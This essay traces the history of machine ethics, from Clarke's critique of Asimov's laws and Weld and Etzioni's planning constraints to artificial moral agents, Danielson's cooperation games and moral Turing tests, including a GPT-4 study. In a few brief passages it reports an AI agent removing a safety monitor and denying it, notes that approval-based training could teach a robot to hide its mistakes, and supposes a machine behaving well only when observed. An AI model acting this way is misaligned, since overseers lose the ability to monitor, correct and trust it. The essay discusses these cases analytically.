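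Whether rules can reliably control a robot also depends on what "reliably" means. People also have to interpret laws, and sometimes do so badly, but laws still make them behave better than they otherwise would. A robot that combined imperfect rules with good judgement might be safer than the person it replaced. The argument from language shows only that rules are not sufficient without good judgement, so they may still be useful. Clarke makes a similar point when he insists that laws can work only as part of a system that includes good senses and sound reasoning.

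### Advice for people who build systems

Clarke saw two ways to use Asimov's laws. Engineers could build laws like these into robots, or they could treat the laws as guidelines for their own work. He explored the second, so most of his advice belongs to computer ethics.

Clarke's first recommendation was that people other than users should have a say in systems that affect them. Asimov's laws protect everybody equally and give a robot's owner no special status, but real organisations design systems mainly for their own benefit and consult users because it improves the return on investment. Clarke pointed out that consumer representatives were already helping to set requirements for electronic payment systems, and that trade unions were negotiating with employers over new technology. For very large systems, he suggested that approval might have to wait until the public had discussed an independent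 study of the likely effects, as often happens with major construction projects.

Clarke also advised designers to be careful about which decisions they automate. A computer can safely make a "structured" decision, one with a known procedure and well-defined data, such as whether an account contains enough money for a withdrawal. Other decisions need common sense. In one of Asimov's novels, for example, household robots clean up the evidence of a murder because nobody has told them to leave it alone. Clarke wanted people to keep such decisions and use computers to gather information and test options. He added that a system should require its users to keep exercising their own expertise, and should not present its results with more authority than they deserve. These requirements might well have answered Weizenbaum's worry that people would defer to computers, but they make a system slower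 to use, which buyers may dislike.

The law should also establish in advance who is liable when a system does harm. This is fairly easy in Asimov's world, because the manufacturer still owns the robots. In the real world, an injured person might have to choose among the manufacturer, the programmer, the owner and the operator, and then spend years in court. Clarke thought people would take more care if everyone knew beforehand who would have to pay. He also wanted two levels of audit. The first would ensure that any built-in laws are always working and that designers follow their guidelines, and the second would check the first.

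Finally, Clarke asked professional associations such as the IEEE Computer Society and the British Computer Society to re-examine their codes of ethics. These codes mostly record standards that already exist informally, so they tend to contain little about new technology. Twenty-five years later, Clarke (2019) complained that professional and industry bodies had been very slow to act on AI, although action had long been needed.

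### Formal conditions against side effects

A few months after Clarke's second article, Weld and Etzioni (1994), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried to build part of the First Law into software. Their paper, *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, does not cite Clarke and addresses a more specific problem with planning programs. A planning program receives a description of the current situation, a goal and a list of possible actions with their effects. It then searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal, without regard to what else those actions do. For example, a robot ordered to fill a pothole might fill it and leave a steamroller in the middle of the road.

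Weld and Etzioni defined two conditions that a user can add. In both, C stands for a statement such as "this file is compressed".

- **dont-disturb(C):** if C is true at the start, it must still be true after every action in the plan.
- **restore(C):** if C is true at the start, it must be true again at the end, unless the goal itself requires it to be false.

The first condition, which covers serious harm, takes priority over the user's orders, and those orders take priority over the second condition, which covers tidiness. Under restore(compressed), for example, a program that has to search old mail may uncompress the files if it compresses them again afterwards. If it can carry out an order only by leaving a file uncompressed, it leaves the file that way.

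The main example of dont-disturb concerns a program with orders to bring disk use below 90%. Its user has added the condition that every file must either remain on the disk or have a copy on backup tape. The program considers deleting a document called paper.tex, which would free some space. It then compares the effects of the deletion with the condition and finds that they would violate it if no copy of paper.tex is on tape. There are four ways to deal with such a conflict:

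| Response | When the program can use it | For paper.tex |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The bad effect was already true at the start | Not possible: the file exists |
| Confront | The effect occurs only in some circumstances, which the program can prevent | Not possible: deleting always removes the file |
| Evade | The program can do something else that keeps the condition true | Copy the file to tape, then delete it |
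| Refuse | Always | Look for another way to free space |

If every way of freeing enough space would violate the condition, the program refuses the order.

This design avoids some of the faults that Clarke had found. Dont-disturb conditions can't deadlock with each other, because a program can satisfy all of them by doing nothing. It doesn't even have to fix violations that existed when it started. The checks are also quick, whereas a program that looked for the best overall plan might have to examine every possible plan.

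Weld and Etzioni achieved this partly by leaving out the half of the First Law about inaction. They considered adding it, so that a program would also stop users from harming themselves, but they expected users to find this extremely annoying. They also feared that the program might neglect useful work because it was always looking for dangers to prevent. Their method assumes that the program has all the relevant information about its situation, that nothing else changes that situation, and that every action has exactly the expected effects. These assumptions are reasonable for some work with files but unrealistic on a busy road.

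The problem of wording remains even with files. If the program could also erase a document's contents and keep the empty file, it would free nearly as much space as by deleting the file. This would satisfy the condition, because the file would still be on the disk, but the document would be destroyed. A user could add a condition about contents, but would have to think of it first. The paper ends with a long list of open questions, including whether these conditions are the right way to represent harm. *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2001) responded to the call to arms seven years later.

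### From Asimov's laws to the Model Spec

Clarke predicted that a real set of laws would have to come from a political process, since it would involve ethics as well as engineering. He expected the result to consist of "fuzzy generalities" that nobody could program. People have nevertheless kept writing rules for robots. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) includes the Three Laws, with and without the Zeroth Law, among its hand-written "constitutions". *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which draws on science fiction to improve how robots behave, also includes both versions among its own.

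OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its AI models should behave, fits the first half of Clarke's prediction fairly well. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. These are very general, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that they frequently conflict. The Spec also contains firm rules and ranks whose instructions take priority through a chain of command, much as Asimov ranked his laws. But Clarke assumed that a programmer would have to turn the rules into exact instructions. OpenAI's models can interpret ordinary language, so they can use general wording, and OpenAI wants them to use judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation.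 Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports the company's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, OpenAI had said that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

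## Allen, Varner and Zinser in 2000: the artificial moral agent and the moral Turing test

Clarke doubted that any list of rules could control a versatile robot, but a machine's ethics could take other forms. In "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent", Allen, Varner and Zinser considered whether a machine could run a complete moral theory, or could acquire its morality by learning or evolution. They also asked how anyone could tell whether such an attempt had worked. They used the term "artificial moral agent" (AMA) for a machine built to take moral considerations into account when it acts. The title alludes to Immanuel Kant's *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics*, and the article is similarly preliminary, surveying the obstacles without offering a design.

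Allen, Varner and Zinser thought the design of an artificial moral agent (AMA) was becoming pressing because AI was moving towards fully autonomous agents. A robot that can do useful things without supervision can also do harm. A care robot strong enough to lift a patient out of bed can drop the patient, and one that can open the medicine cupboard can take out the wrong drug. They were concerned about harm to all sentient beings, including the animals that Asimov's laws leave unprotected, and they allowed for machines that do harm deliberately as well as through ignorance.

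Rosalind Picard, who heads research on computing and emotion at MIT and published *Affective Computing* in 1997, makes a similar point in a sentence quoted in MIT Media Lab's *Teaching robots right from wrong*: "The greater the freedom of a machine, the more ..." A hospital cart that runs on rails, for example, needs little more than a bumper. A cart that steers itself along corridors may have to choose between delaying a nurse in a hurry and making a patient on crutches step aside. If the cart also decides which ward gets its medicines first, it needs a standard for ranking the wards. Like Waldrop's argument, Picard's applies only once people have chosen to leave such decisions to a machine.

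Allen, Varner and Zinser saw two difficulties. Ethicists disagree about which moral principles are right, and even about what it takes to be a moral agent. If everyone agreed on a theory, a computer might still be unable to do the calculations.

### What a moral agent has to be

John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, held that someone who saves a drowning person does the right thing, whether out of duty or in the hope of payment. By this standard, a lifeguard robot acts rightly if it rescues the swimmers who need help, however its program works. Kant gave moral credit only to people who act from duty, so a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because honesty is good for business does what duty requires but deserves no moral credit.

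The disagreement affects what an engineer has to build. Suppose two automated tills always give the correct change. The designers of one found that accurate change brings customers back, and programmed it to maximise repeat business. The other gives correct change because it has worked out that cheating is wrong. Mill would judge their actions equally right, so he would accept either design as long as cheating remained unprofitable. A Kantian would accept only the second, and would have to look inside the machine to tell which it was.

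*Did HAL Commit Murder?* suggests that the machine must also be able to consider more than its task. Dennett imagines a grandmaster who secretly throws a game of chess to save a life or keep a promise. A player who refused might deserve blame. Deep Blue could never face that choice. Dennett thinks it would have to be able to consider things beyond chess before it could be fully responsible, so even perfect reasoning about a narrow task may not be enough for moral agency.

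In later work with Wendell Wallach and others, Allen recommended that engineers put off the question of whether a machine is really a moral agent and try to build one that acts as if it were. This lets a project start, but the machine still needs some way to decide what to do.

### Consequences without end

Gips had already listed the components of a utilitarian robot and expressed its goal as a weighted sum of everyone's well-being. Allen, Varner and Zinser were more concerned with when the robot could stop calculating. Every action has consequences that lead to further consequences, and utilitarianism doesn't specify a point after which they no longer matter, so a robot that tried to consider them all would never act.

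Even a modest amount of foresight takes a lot of computation. Suppose a robot considers ten ways that events could develop at each step, and can evaluate a billion outcomes per second. Looking nine steps ahead would take one second, twelve steps about 17 minutes, and fifteen steps more than eleven days. If a patient is choking, the robot has to act on a very short forecast.

The obvious remedy is to set a horizon beyond which the robot ignores consequences, but the choice of horizon can change which action is best. Suppose a robot is deciding whether to give a patient an antibiotic for a mild infection. The drug will benefit the patient by 5 units within a week, but it will also encourage resistant bacteria that harm future patients by 8 units over the next ten years. With a one-month horizon, the robot counts only the benefit and gives the drug. If the horizon is ten years, the total is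 5 − 8 = −3, so it withholds the drug. Whoever sets the horizon therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, how much future patients count.

A utilitarian could reply that an action's distant effects are so hard to predict that the good and bad ones roughly cancel out in expectation. This is reasonable for most small actions. Moving a chair might affect who meets whom in the corridor, and so who marries whom, but the robot has no reason to expect the result to be better or worse. The reply fails for antibiotics, because their harm is distant but fairly predictable. The robot would need to know which distant effects are predictable before it could safely ignore the rest.

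To decide for itself how long to think, the robot would have to compare the benefit of a better decision with what would be lost by delaying. But to estimate the benefit, it has to guess what further thought would reveal, and making a good guess takes time too. At some point the designer has to give it a rule of thumb. Taking the first action that is good enough would shorten the search, but the robot would still have to look far enough ahead to know that an action was good enough.

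Chess programs have the same problem with time and, like Samuel's checkers program, handle it well by looking a few moves ahead and scoring the position. But every chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so programmers can compare the scores with the results and improve the scoring. The designer of a utilitarian robot has no similar way to check its estimate of a situation, especially when the effects on people continue for years.

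### Stating and testing a maxim

Kant's categorical imperative looks easier to compute, because it tests the principle behind an action, which Kant called a maxim, and doesn't add up effects. In a typical maxim, an agent intends to do a certain action, in certain circumstances, to achieve a certain goal. To apply the test, an AMA would have to:

1. state its own maxim, including its goal;
2. work out what would happen if every agent in similar circumstances acted on the same maxim;
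3. check whether the action would still achieve the goal in that world, and whether it could consistently want such a world.

Suppose several delivery robots share one charging point, and each gives up its turn only if the others have kept at least 80% of their recent promises. One robot needs to charge until two o'clock but promises to finish by noon so that another will give up its turn. Its maxim is to make a false promise whenever that will get it the charger. If every robot did this, the share of promises kept would soon fall below 80%, and no robot would give up its turn for a promise. The false promise would no longer achieve its goal, so the maxim fails the test and the robot must not make the promise.

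As with Gert's test for exceptions, the result depends on how the robot describes what it is doing. It could describe the same action as making a false promise on a Tuesday, to robot 14, when its own battery is at exactly 7%. These circumstances rarely occur together, so every robot could act on this maxim and still keep nearly all its promises. The maxim therefore passes the test, as would almost any lie described in enough detail.

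Harmless maxims can also fail. A robot might plan to charge at six in the morning because the charger is free then. If every robot did this, the charger would be busy at six and the plan wouldn't work, though nobody would call it immoral. The robot can avoid the problem by describing its plan as charging whenever the charger is free, but its reason for preferring this description can't depend on already knowing the right answer.

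Kantians can answer that the maxim is the principle an agent acts on, not any description that happens to fit. This is hard to apply to people, who are often unsure of their real reasons, but it may be easier to apply to some machines. If the charging program never checks the day of the week, an engineer can confirm by reading the code that Tuesday plays no part in its decisions. This check doesn't work for a neural network, because nobody can simply read how it reaches its decisions.

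The second step is hard even if the robot states its maxim well. The robot has to understand its own goals and the psychology of other agents, and then model how a whole population would behave. The 80% threshold made this easy for the delivery robots, but no one knows the equivalent figure for people. Kant's test therefore also requires difficult predictions, but it limits them, because the robot models one imagined world for each maxim instead of following every consequence of an action indefinitely.

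### Learning instead of calculating

Because both theories are hard to compute, Allen, Varner and Zinser also considered machines that acquire moral behaviour without starting from a theory. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) cite the article among the sources of the now standard distinction between top-down approaches, which program a machine to follow an ethical theory, and bottom-up approaches, which let moral behaviour develop from experience.

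Learning is an attractive approach because children become reasonably decent without studying moral philosophy. A trainer could approve or disapprove of what a machine does, and the machine would come to repeat whatever earned approval. It would not need to decide how far ahead to calculate consequences or what maxim to act on. But the trainer can respond only to what they notice. They may reprimand a robot that reports spilling some medicine but not one that hides the spill, so the training would teach the robot to conceal its mistakes.

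A machine that observes people learns what they prefer, which may not be what is right. Good's plan to learn from medical consultants has the same problem. Kim and colleagues similarly distinguish between "values" as people's preferences and "values" as ethical principles that people can reasonably defend.

The evolutionary approach needs no trainer. A programmer fills a simulated world with programs that follow different strategies, lets them interact, and makes more copies of the ones that do well. If moral strategies do well, they will spread without anyone identifying them in advance.

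### Danielson's players

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson had built "moral robots" that did better than amoral competitors in a tournament. The robots were short programs that played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the row player's listed first.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
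|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gets a player 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. A player who cares only about its own payoff will therefore defect whatever it expects the other to do. When both players reason this way, they get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

Playing the game repeatedly can solve the problem, because each player can punish the other's last defection. Danielson, following the philosopher David Gauthier, didn't consider this a moral solution, since a player that cooperates only to avoid punishment still pursues its own interest in every round. He wanted players that would refrain from taking an advantage. They could do this safely if they could find out what kind of player they faced, so he let his programs examine each other's principles before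 choosing.

Four strategies illustrate how this works. An unconditional defector always defects, and an unconditional cooperator always cooperates. A conditional cooperator cooperates with any player that will cooperate with it. A reciprocal cooperator cooperates only with a player whose cooperation depends on its own. Each row of the next table shows what one strategy earns against each of the four, including itself.

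| Strategy | Against unconditional cooperator | Against unconditional defector | Against conditional cooperator | Against reciprocal cooperator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Unconditional defector | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Conditional cooperator | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The conditional cooperator beats the defector because other discriminating players cooperate with it. It scores 2 with each of them, while the defector scores only 1. It gives up one point by not exploiting the unconditional cooperator, but gains more than it loses. This supports Danielson's claim that a moral constraint can benefit even a selfish player.

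The reciprocal cooperator does better still, but only because it exploits the unconditional cooperator, which cooperates even with players that defect. Danielson followed his chapter on reciprocal cooperation with one called "A moral monster?" The question is fair, because the most successful of the four strategies treats fellow cooperators well but takes advantage of any that cooperate unconditionally.

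A serious problem with using evolution to produce an artificial moral agent is that programs evolve to treat others well only when those others can do something for them in return. A patient in a coma or a laboratory animal can't, but Allen, Varner and Zinser wanted machines to consider every sentient being. A programmer could change the payoffs to penalize neglecting the helpless, but would then be supplying the morality that was supposed to evolve.

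Cooperators also need to recognise each other. Let x be the share of conditional cooperators in a population where everyone else always defects, and let e be the chance that a cooperator mistakes a defector for another cooperator. If cooperators always recognise each other, the average payoffs are:

- conditional cooperator: 2x + (1 − e)(1 − x)
- defector: (1 + 2e)x + (1 − x)

The cooperators do better than the defectors when x, their share of the population, is greater than e/(1 − e), where e is how often they are wrong. If they never make mistakes, even a few of them will outperform the defectors. If they are wrong 20% of the time, they need to make up more than a quarter of the population, and if they are wrong half the time, they can't get ahead. Danielson's result may apply better to machines dealing with machines than to machines dealing with people, because programs can reveal their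 principles to each other by sharing code and people can't.

Even with shared code, two conditional cooperators could get stuck, each waiting to see what the other would do. A program could avoid this by cooperating with exact copies of itself, but it would then reject a program that followed the same principle in different code.

A strategy that works in one game may also do badly in another. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, studied the interplay of moral rules in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which he took to represent contractual situations, and the game of Chicken. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the worst result is that neither gives way, so a driver facing a stubborn opponent does better to give way. A conditional cooperator that refused to do so would crash, although the same firmness protects it from exploitation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.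 An AMA that evolved in one kind of situation would therefore have to recognise when it was in another.

Researchers have since combined such games with learning. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives learning agents different "moral" rewards, some based on consequences and some on norms or virtues, and has pairs of them repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma and two other games. One simple consequence-based reward would be the sum of both players' payoffs. In the first table, cooperating raises that sum from 3 to 4 if the other player cooperates and from 2 to 3 if the other defects. An agent trained on this reward would learn to cooperate unconditionally, and a defector would exploit it every time. In such work the agents learn how to act, but a designer has already chosen a moral theory by choosing the reward.

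### Three versions of the moral Turing test

If ethicists can't agree on a moral theory, they will also disagree about whether a given machine is moral. Allen, Varner and Zinser considered avoiding this problem with a moral Turing test (MTT), in which judges try to tell a machine's moral talk or conduct from a human's. They discussed three versions of the test.

The simplest moral Turing test is an ordinary Turing test with the conversation restricted to morality. The machine passes if the judges can't identify it more often than they would by guessing. It could pass without being moral, since a swindler can also talk convincingly about honesty. A good machine could also fail. A rescue robot might always go to the most badly injured person first but be unable to say why, and young children behave well long before they can give their reasons. A Kantian would worry less about the emphasis on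 reasons, since Kant thought they were essential to morality.

Another version of the test compares actions instead of conversation. Judges read pairs of descriptions of real, morally significant actions, one by a human and one by an AMA, with every clue to their identity removed. The machine fails if the judges identify it more often than chance. A machine could fail by behaving better than humans do. Suppose each description concerns someone who finds a lost wallet, and the humans return it 70% of the time while the machine always does. A judge who knows this can identify the machine with certainty when the human has kept the wallet, and has to guess when both have returned it. The judge will be right 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65% of the time, so the machine fails, although it could pass if it also kept the wallet 30% of the time.

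In the comparative MTT, judges therefore say which of the two agents acted less morally. The machine passes if they don't pick it more often than the human. The machine that returns every wallet now passes easily. But the count ignores how serious each failure is. A hospital robot could be slightly more considerate than the nurses in 97 of 100 comparisons and, in the other three, leave a patient to die because it is behind with its deliveries. It would still pass, though no hospital would keep it.

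A stricter test could require that judges never consider the machine worse than the human. That would rule out the hospital robot, but judges make mistakes. If they wrongly prefer the human in 1% of comparisons, a faultless machine has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through 100 of them.

Any comparison with people also has a more basic weakness, since people often behave badly. Allen, Varner and Zinser thought that human-like performance might therefore be unacceptable in a machine, and that moral perfection might be impossible to compute. An acceptable AMA would then have to be better than people but still imperfect, and the MTT can't determine how much better is enough.

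### Testing GPT-4's moral explanations

No language model could make a serious attempt at the test for more than two decades. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They chose ten short scenarios in which someone breaks a norm. Five involved moral transgressions, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five involved only breaches of social convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral.

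For the human answers, 68 philosophy undergraduates explained why each act was or wasn't wrong, and the researchers kept a highly rated answer to each scenario. GPT-4 received the same question with a limit of 600 characters, and the researchers used its first answer every time. They corrected grammar in both sets and removed phrases such as "in my opinion". GPT-4's answers still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the human answers.

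A sample of 299 US adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender and ethnicity, completed the survey. The researchers excluded 13 who failed attention or comprehension checks, leaving 286. In the first part, participants saw each pair of answers without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They compared the answers on ten points, such as which author was more virtuous and which answer they agreed with more. When asked afterwards, only seven participants guessed that some of the answers came from a machine.

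Participants favored GPT-4 on seven of the ten qualities: intelligence, rationality, trustworthiness, virtue, fairness, being a better person, and agreement. There was no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. The advantage was consistent but moderate. On a scale from −10 (preferred GPT-4 in all ten pairs) to +10 (preferred the human in all ten), the median was −3 for intelligence and −1 for virtue. A participant who preferred GPT-4 five times, the human twice and neither three times would score −3.

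The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. They had predicted that people would do no better than chance, but the median participant got seven out of ten right, and 80% were right more than half the time. The share of correct answers ranged from 58% for a case of arson to 82% for someone trying on a shirt in a shop. GPT-4 therefore passed a form of the comparative MTT but failed the test of identification.

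Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have identified GPT-4 because its answers were better, as Allen, Varner and Zinser had warned. But in their results, participants preferred GPT-4 more strongly in the moral scenarios than in the conventional ones, yet found it slightly harder to identify there, when it should have been easier if quality was the clue. When asked what had differed between the answers, 70% of participants mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. Ordinary differences in style may therefore explain much of the result, though people's accounts of how they decided aren't very reliable.

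The experiment is also further from the comparative MTT than its name suggests. Allen, Varner and Zinser wanted judges to compare the actions of a human and a machine, but these participants compared short explanations. Almost everyone agrees that armed robbery is wrong, so the scenarios reveal little about how GPT-4 would handle a case where thoughtful people disagree. GPT-4 also wrote in its normal style and was not told to sound like a student. A newer model told to do so might well escape identification, which would be good evidence of its skill at imitation but much weaker evidence about its morals.

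The researchers were most concerned that people might accept harmful moral advice because it sounded so good. Participants said they were fairly unwilling to consult a chatbot about morality, averaging 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. But they had preferred the chatbot's answers when they didn't know the source, so their reluctance may not protect them when an answer is unlabeled.

### Whether passing is enough

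*Designing and Applying a Moral Turing Test*, an extended version of a 2018 conference paper, credits "Prolegomena" with starting the debate about the MTT and treats imitation as the core of the test. Critics have mostly attacked the test for its reliance on imitation. In *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, Thomas and Hussain (2023) object that its various versions examine how well a machine talks, not what it does, although morality is mainly about action. This objection applies to the conversational version and to the GPT-4 experiment, but it seems unfair to the other two versions in "Prolegomena", where judges read about real actions. Still, a written description may leave out something important.

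Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, in *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test* (2015), consider whether it matters that the test assesses only behaviour and not the machine's internal processes. The answer depends largely on the earlier dispute about moral agency. If Mill is right, outward behaviour is most of what needs checking, but if Kant is right, no amount of good behaviour can establish that the machine acted for the right reason. The test therefore doesn't avoid disagreement about ethics as completely as its inventors had hoped.

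In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) propose replacing the test with verification. They argue that a test based on imitation can reward deception and poor reasoning, and may hold a machine to a lower standard than it could meet. They want engineers to design systems whose decisions are transparent and explicitly based on norms, so that people can check in advance how the systems will behave.

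Suppose a medicine robot must never give a patient a drug on the patient's allergy list. Judges could read accounts of a thousand deliveries without seeing one where the robot had to apply this rule. An engineer with access to the design could verify that the robot always checks the allergy list before handing over a drug. Verification is clearly better here, especially since rare cases are often dangerous.

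But verification shows only that the robot follows its norms, and the norms may be bad. If the allergy list is out of date, or the rule should have an exception for a patient who will otherwise die, the robot can pass every check and still do the wrong thing. People reading about what it did might notice the mistake. Verification also requires norms that an engineer can find in the system, and a trained neural network like GPT-4 doesn't contain a list of them. For such a system, examining its behaviour may be the best method available, despite the weaknesses Arnold and Scheutz describe.

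Bohn (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, defends the test as a good "sufficiency test" for whether an AI acts morally. On this view, passing is good evidence that it does, but a moral machine can still fail, so the machine that returns every wallet is not a counterexample. Diane Proudfoot responded the same year with "Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test", and Bohn answered in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025).

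A sufficiency test still allows the opposite error, in which a machine passes but isn't moral. How likely this is depends on what the judges see. If they see only conversation, it is very likely, because a swindler could pass. If they see years of conduct, including many occasions when the machine could have profited from doing wrong undetected, a pass would be much stronger evidence that the machine is moral. A pass could still mislead if the machine knew which occasions the judges would hear about and behaved well only on those.

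## Why the authors wrote: practical autonomy, better ethics and professional duty

Waldrop, Gips, Clarke, and Allen, Varner and Zinser all asked how to make machines behave well, but not all for the same reason. One reason was that people were already handing decisions to machines. Another was that trying to program ethics would teach people about ethics. Clarke added that professionals owe care to everyone their systems affect. Yudkowsky, by contrast, proposed Friendly AI because a machine might improve itself until nobody could control it.

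| | Machine in mind | How soon | Harm feared | Remedy | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waldrop | Increasingly intelligent computers and robots | Gradually | Values that nobody chose | A theory and practice of machine ethics | AI researchers, and buyers of his book |
| Gips | Free-ranging mobile robots | Not yet | Hardly any | Programs that reason about ethics | Researchers at a workshop |
| Clarke | Any computer system that acts on the world | Already | Injury, financial loss, lost jobs | Consultation, audits, clear liability, better codes | Computing professionals |
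| Allen, Varner and Zinser | Fully autonomous agents | Soon | Harm to any sentient being | Machines that take moral considerations into account | Readers of an AI journal |

None of them set a date. Gips stands out because he was barely worried at all, and found it "exciting to contemplate ethical robots".

### Decisions already left to machines

Clarke thought that many computer systems were already robotic and that people had to manage their impact "now". The harms he had in mind included injury, financial loss, damaged reputations, and the loss of self-respect that people may feel when a robot takes over their job. A machine doesn't have to be very intelligent to cause harm. For example, a warehouse system can use simple arithmetic to set an exhausting pace for its workers.

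Allen, Varner and Zinser based their argument on where AI was heading, and Allen later added an example from his own life. In *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), Allen, Wallach and Smit describe a drive Allen made from Texas to California. Near the Pacific coast, one of his credit cards failed at a fuel pump. The card company's computer had flagged the purchase as suspicious because it was almost 2,000 miles from his home and he hadn't used the card on the way. Allen telephoned the company and explained, and an employee removed the flag. Little was at stake at the pump, but Allen and his colleagues ask how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation.

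They also explain why careful engineers may not be enough. Hundreds of people can contribute to one machine, and different companies may make its parts, so perhaps nobody fully understands how the whole will respond to something new. This is a problem for Clarke's remedies, which depend mostly on people taking care. If nobody can foresee what a system will do, consulting the people it affects will miss some harms. It is also a problem for machine ethics, because a component that makes moral judgements is one more part that could interact with the others in unexpected ways.

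Waldrop and Gips were less concerned with existing machines. Waldrop expected built-in values to matter more as machines became more intelligent, and Gips asked what robots should do once they are free-ranging. Specialists later gave existing machines more prominence. In 2007, Anderson and Anderson began their list of reasons for machine ethics with the ethical effects of what machines were already doing and were likely to do.

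### Learning ethics by programming it

Gips borrowed an argument from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who held that people don't really understand something until they can teach it to a computer. Gips thought building ethical robots could be a new approach to ethics. Philosophers look for general principles of conduct, while psychologists and sociologists study how people actually live, including people regarded as saints. A robot builder can't leave a principle vague, because the program has to do something in every case.

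Gips hoped that this work would reveal the assumptions in ethical theories and that "we will learn how to behave more ethically ourselves". Knuth's argument supports the hope for better understanding much more than the hope for better behaviour. Someone who programs a robot to share her priorities may discover that she counts her brother's well-being five times as much as a stranger's. She then understands her own ethics better, but she may see no reason to change.

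Waldrop valued the effort to understand machine ethics "for its own sake" as well as for its practical use. In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2010 interview, Allen called building artificial moral agents "partly a project of self-evaluation". He said many of the limits of such machines come from people's poor understanding of what makes humans moral agents. Clarke, by contrast, looked to Asimov's stories for lessons about controlling machines, not about right and wrong.

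People who want to learn about ethics may need to do different work from people who want to prevent harm. If a program applies Kant's test and reaches an absurd verdict, that is useful to someone studying Kant because it may expose a gap in the theory, but in a hospital the same verdict is a dangerous fault. Gips could therefore settle for raising questions, while Clarke's readers had to deliver systems.

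### Care for people outside the project

Clarke told computing professionals that they could no longer treat the effects of their work as "someone else's problem". He warned them about several habits of thought that he called imperatives. Under the technological imperative, people do whatever technology makes possible; under the economic imperative, they do whatever is more efficient; and under the marketing imperative, they supply whatever customers will pay for. Suppose a software firm can automate loan refusals, the change would save money, and banks want to buy it. A firm following any of these three imperatives would go ahead without considering the applicants.

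He also gave professionals a more self-interested reason to take care. People who stood to lose from robots might campaign against them, even violently, and the backlash could be considerable if a robot-based economy made no fair adjustments for those people. Designers therefore had to anticipate opposition and manage the politics of their projects. But self-interest gives designers a reason to protect only people with enough power to cause trouble. A trade union can delay a project, but loan applicants whom a program turns down one at a time probably can't. Clarke's concern for everyone a system affects includes those applicants, so that concern has to rest on duty.

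Allen and colleagues also appealed to industry in 2006, arguing that moral machines would not hold companies back because companies could use them in situations that would otherwise be too risky. This argument makes machine ethics more attractive to companies, but it also means that success would put machines in charge of more decisions, perhaps including some that Weizenbaum thought people should make. Clarke wanted people and computers to complement each other rather than to extend machines' role in this way, and he called "unneeded artificial intelligence" a chimera.

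Professional duty plays little part in the other early writings. Gips mentioned the ethics of building and using computers only to set it aside, citing a book of readings. Waldrop's title, "A Question of Responsibility", suggests some sympathy with the idea of professional duty, but he does not seem to have meant only one profession when he said that "we" must think carefully about built-in values.

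### How the 2000 article came about

Allen recalled in 2010 that "one of artificial intelligence's luminaries" had compiled a list of topics where philosophers could help, including how to make a machine behave ethically. He had just received an invitation to write for an AI journal, and the question "seemed like an interesting challenge", so he decided to see where he could take it.

Allen did not name the luminary or the journal. The invitation presumably came from the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, which published the article, but the luminary's identity is unknown.

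Allen was a philosopher of science and mind who had worked mostly on animal cognition and had taken postgraduate courses in computer science, specialising in AI. He was not an ethicist, so he took his ideas to Varner, a colleague who was, and Varner agreed to be a co-author. Allen had first asked whether a computer could carry out the calculations that Kant's or Bentham's theory requires, which helps explain why so much of the article is about computation.

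The article gives a different reason for studying artificial moral agents, which is that autonomous machines can do harm. Both accounts can be true, because a researcher can take up a problem because it is interesting and an editor has asked for an article, and then conclude that the problem is important. But the danger the article describes may not have been what prompted Allen to write it.

### Allen's scepticism about the Singularity

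In *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), Allen wrote, "I am skeptical about the Singularity". He thought many singularitarians assumed a lot, including that intelligence is fundamentally computational. He added that the optimists among them expected superhuman machines to be essentially friendly to people, but he thought "friendly A.I." would take considerable scientific progress. Yudkowsky would have agreed that friendliness was not automatic.

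In the 2010 interview, Allen was "a bit more pessimistic" than people who predicted a rapid take-off within 25 to 30 years. But he said he would be very surprised if his grandchildren or great-grandchildren were not surrounded by robots that could do anything a person can.

Allen did not think scepticism was a reason to wait. He argued that newer research in neuroscience and related fields had weakened the idea that the mind is a digital computer, but had also improved computer simulations of intelligent agents, which would control more and more machines. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy replied that nobody had any idea how to make machines follow moral principles, and that people should not be trying. Allen answered that it could still be worth building something well short of a full moral agent.

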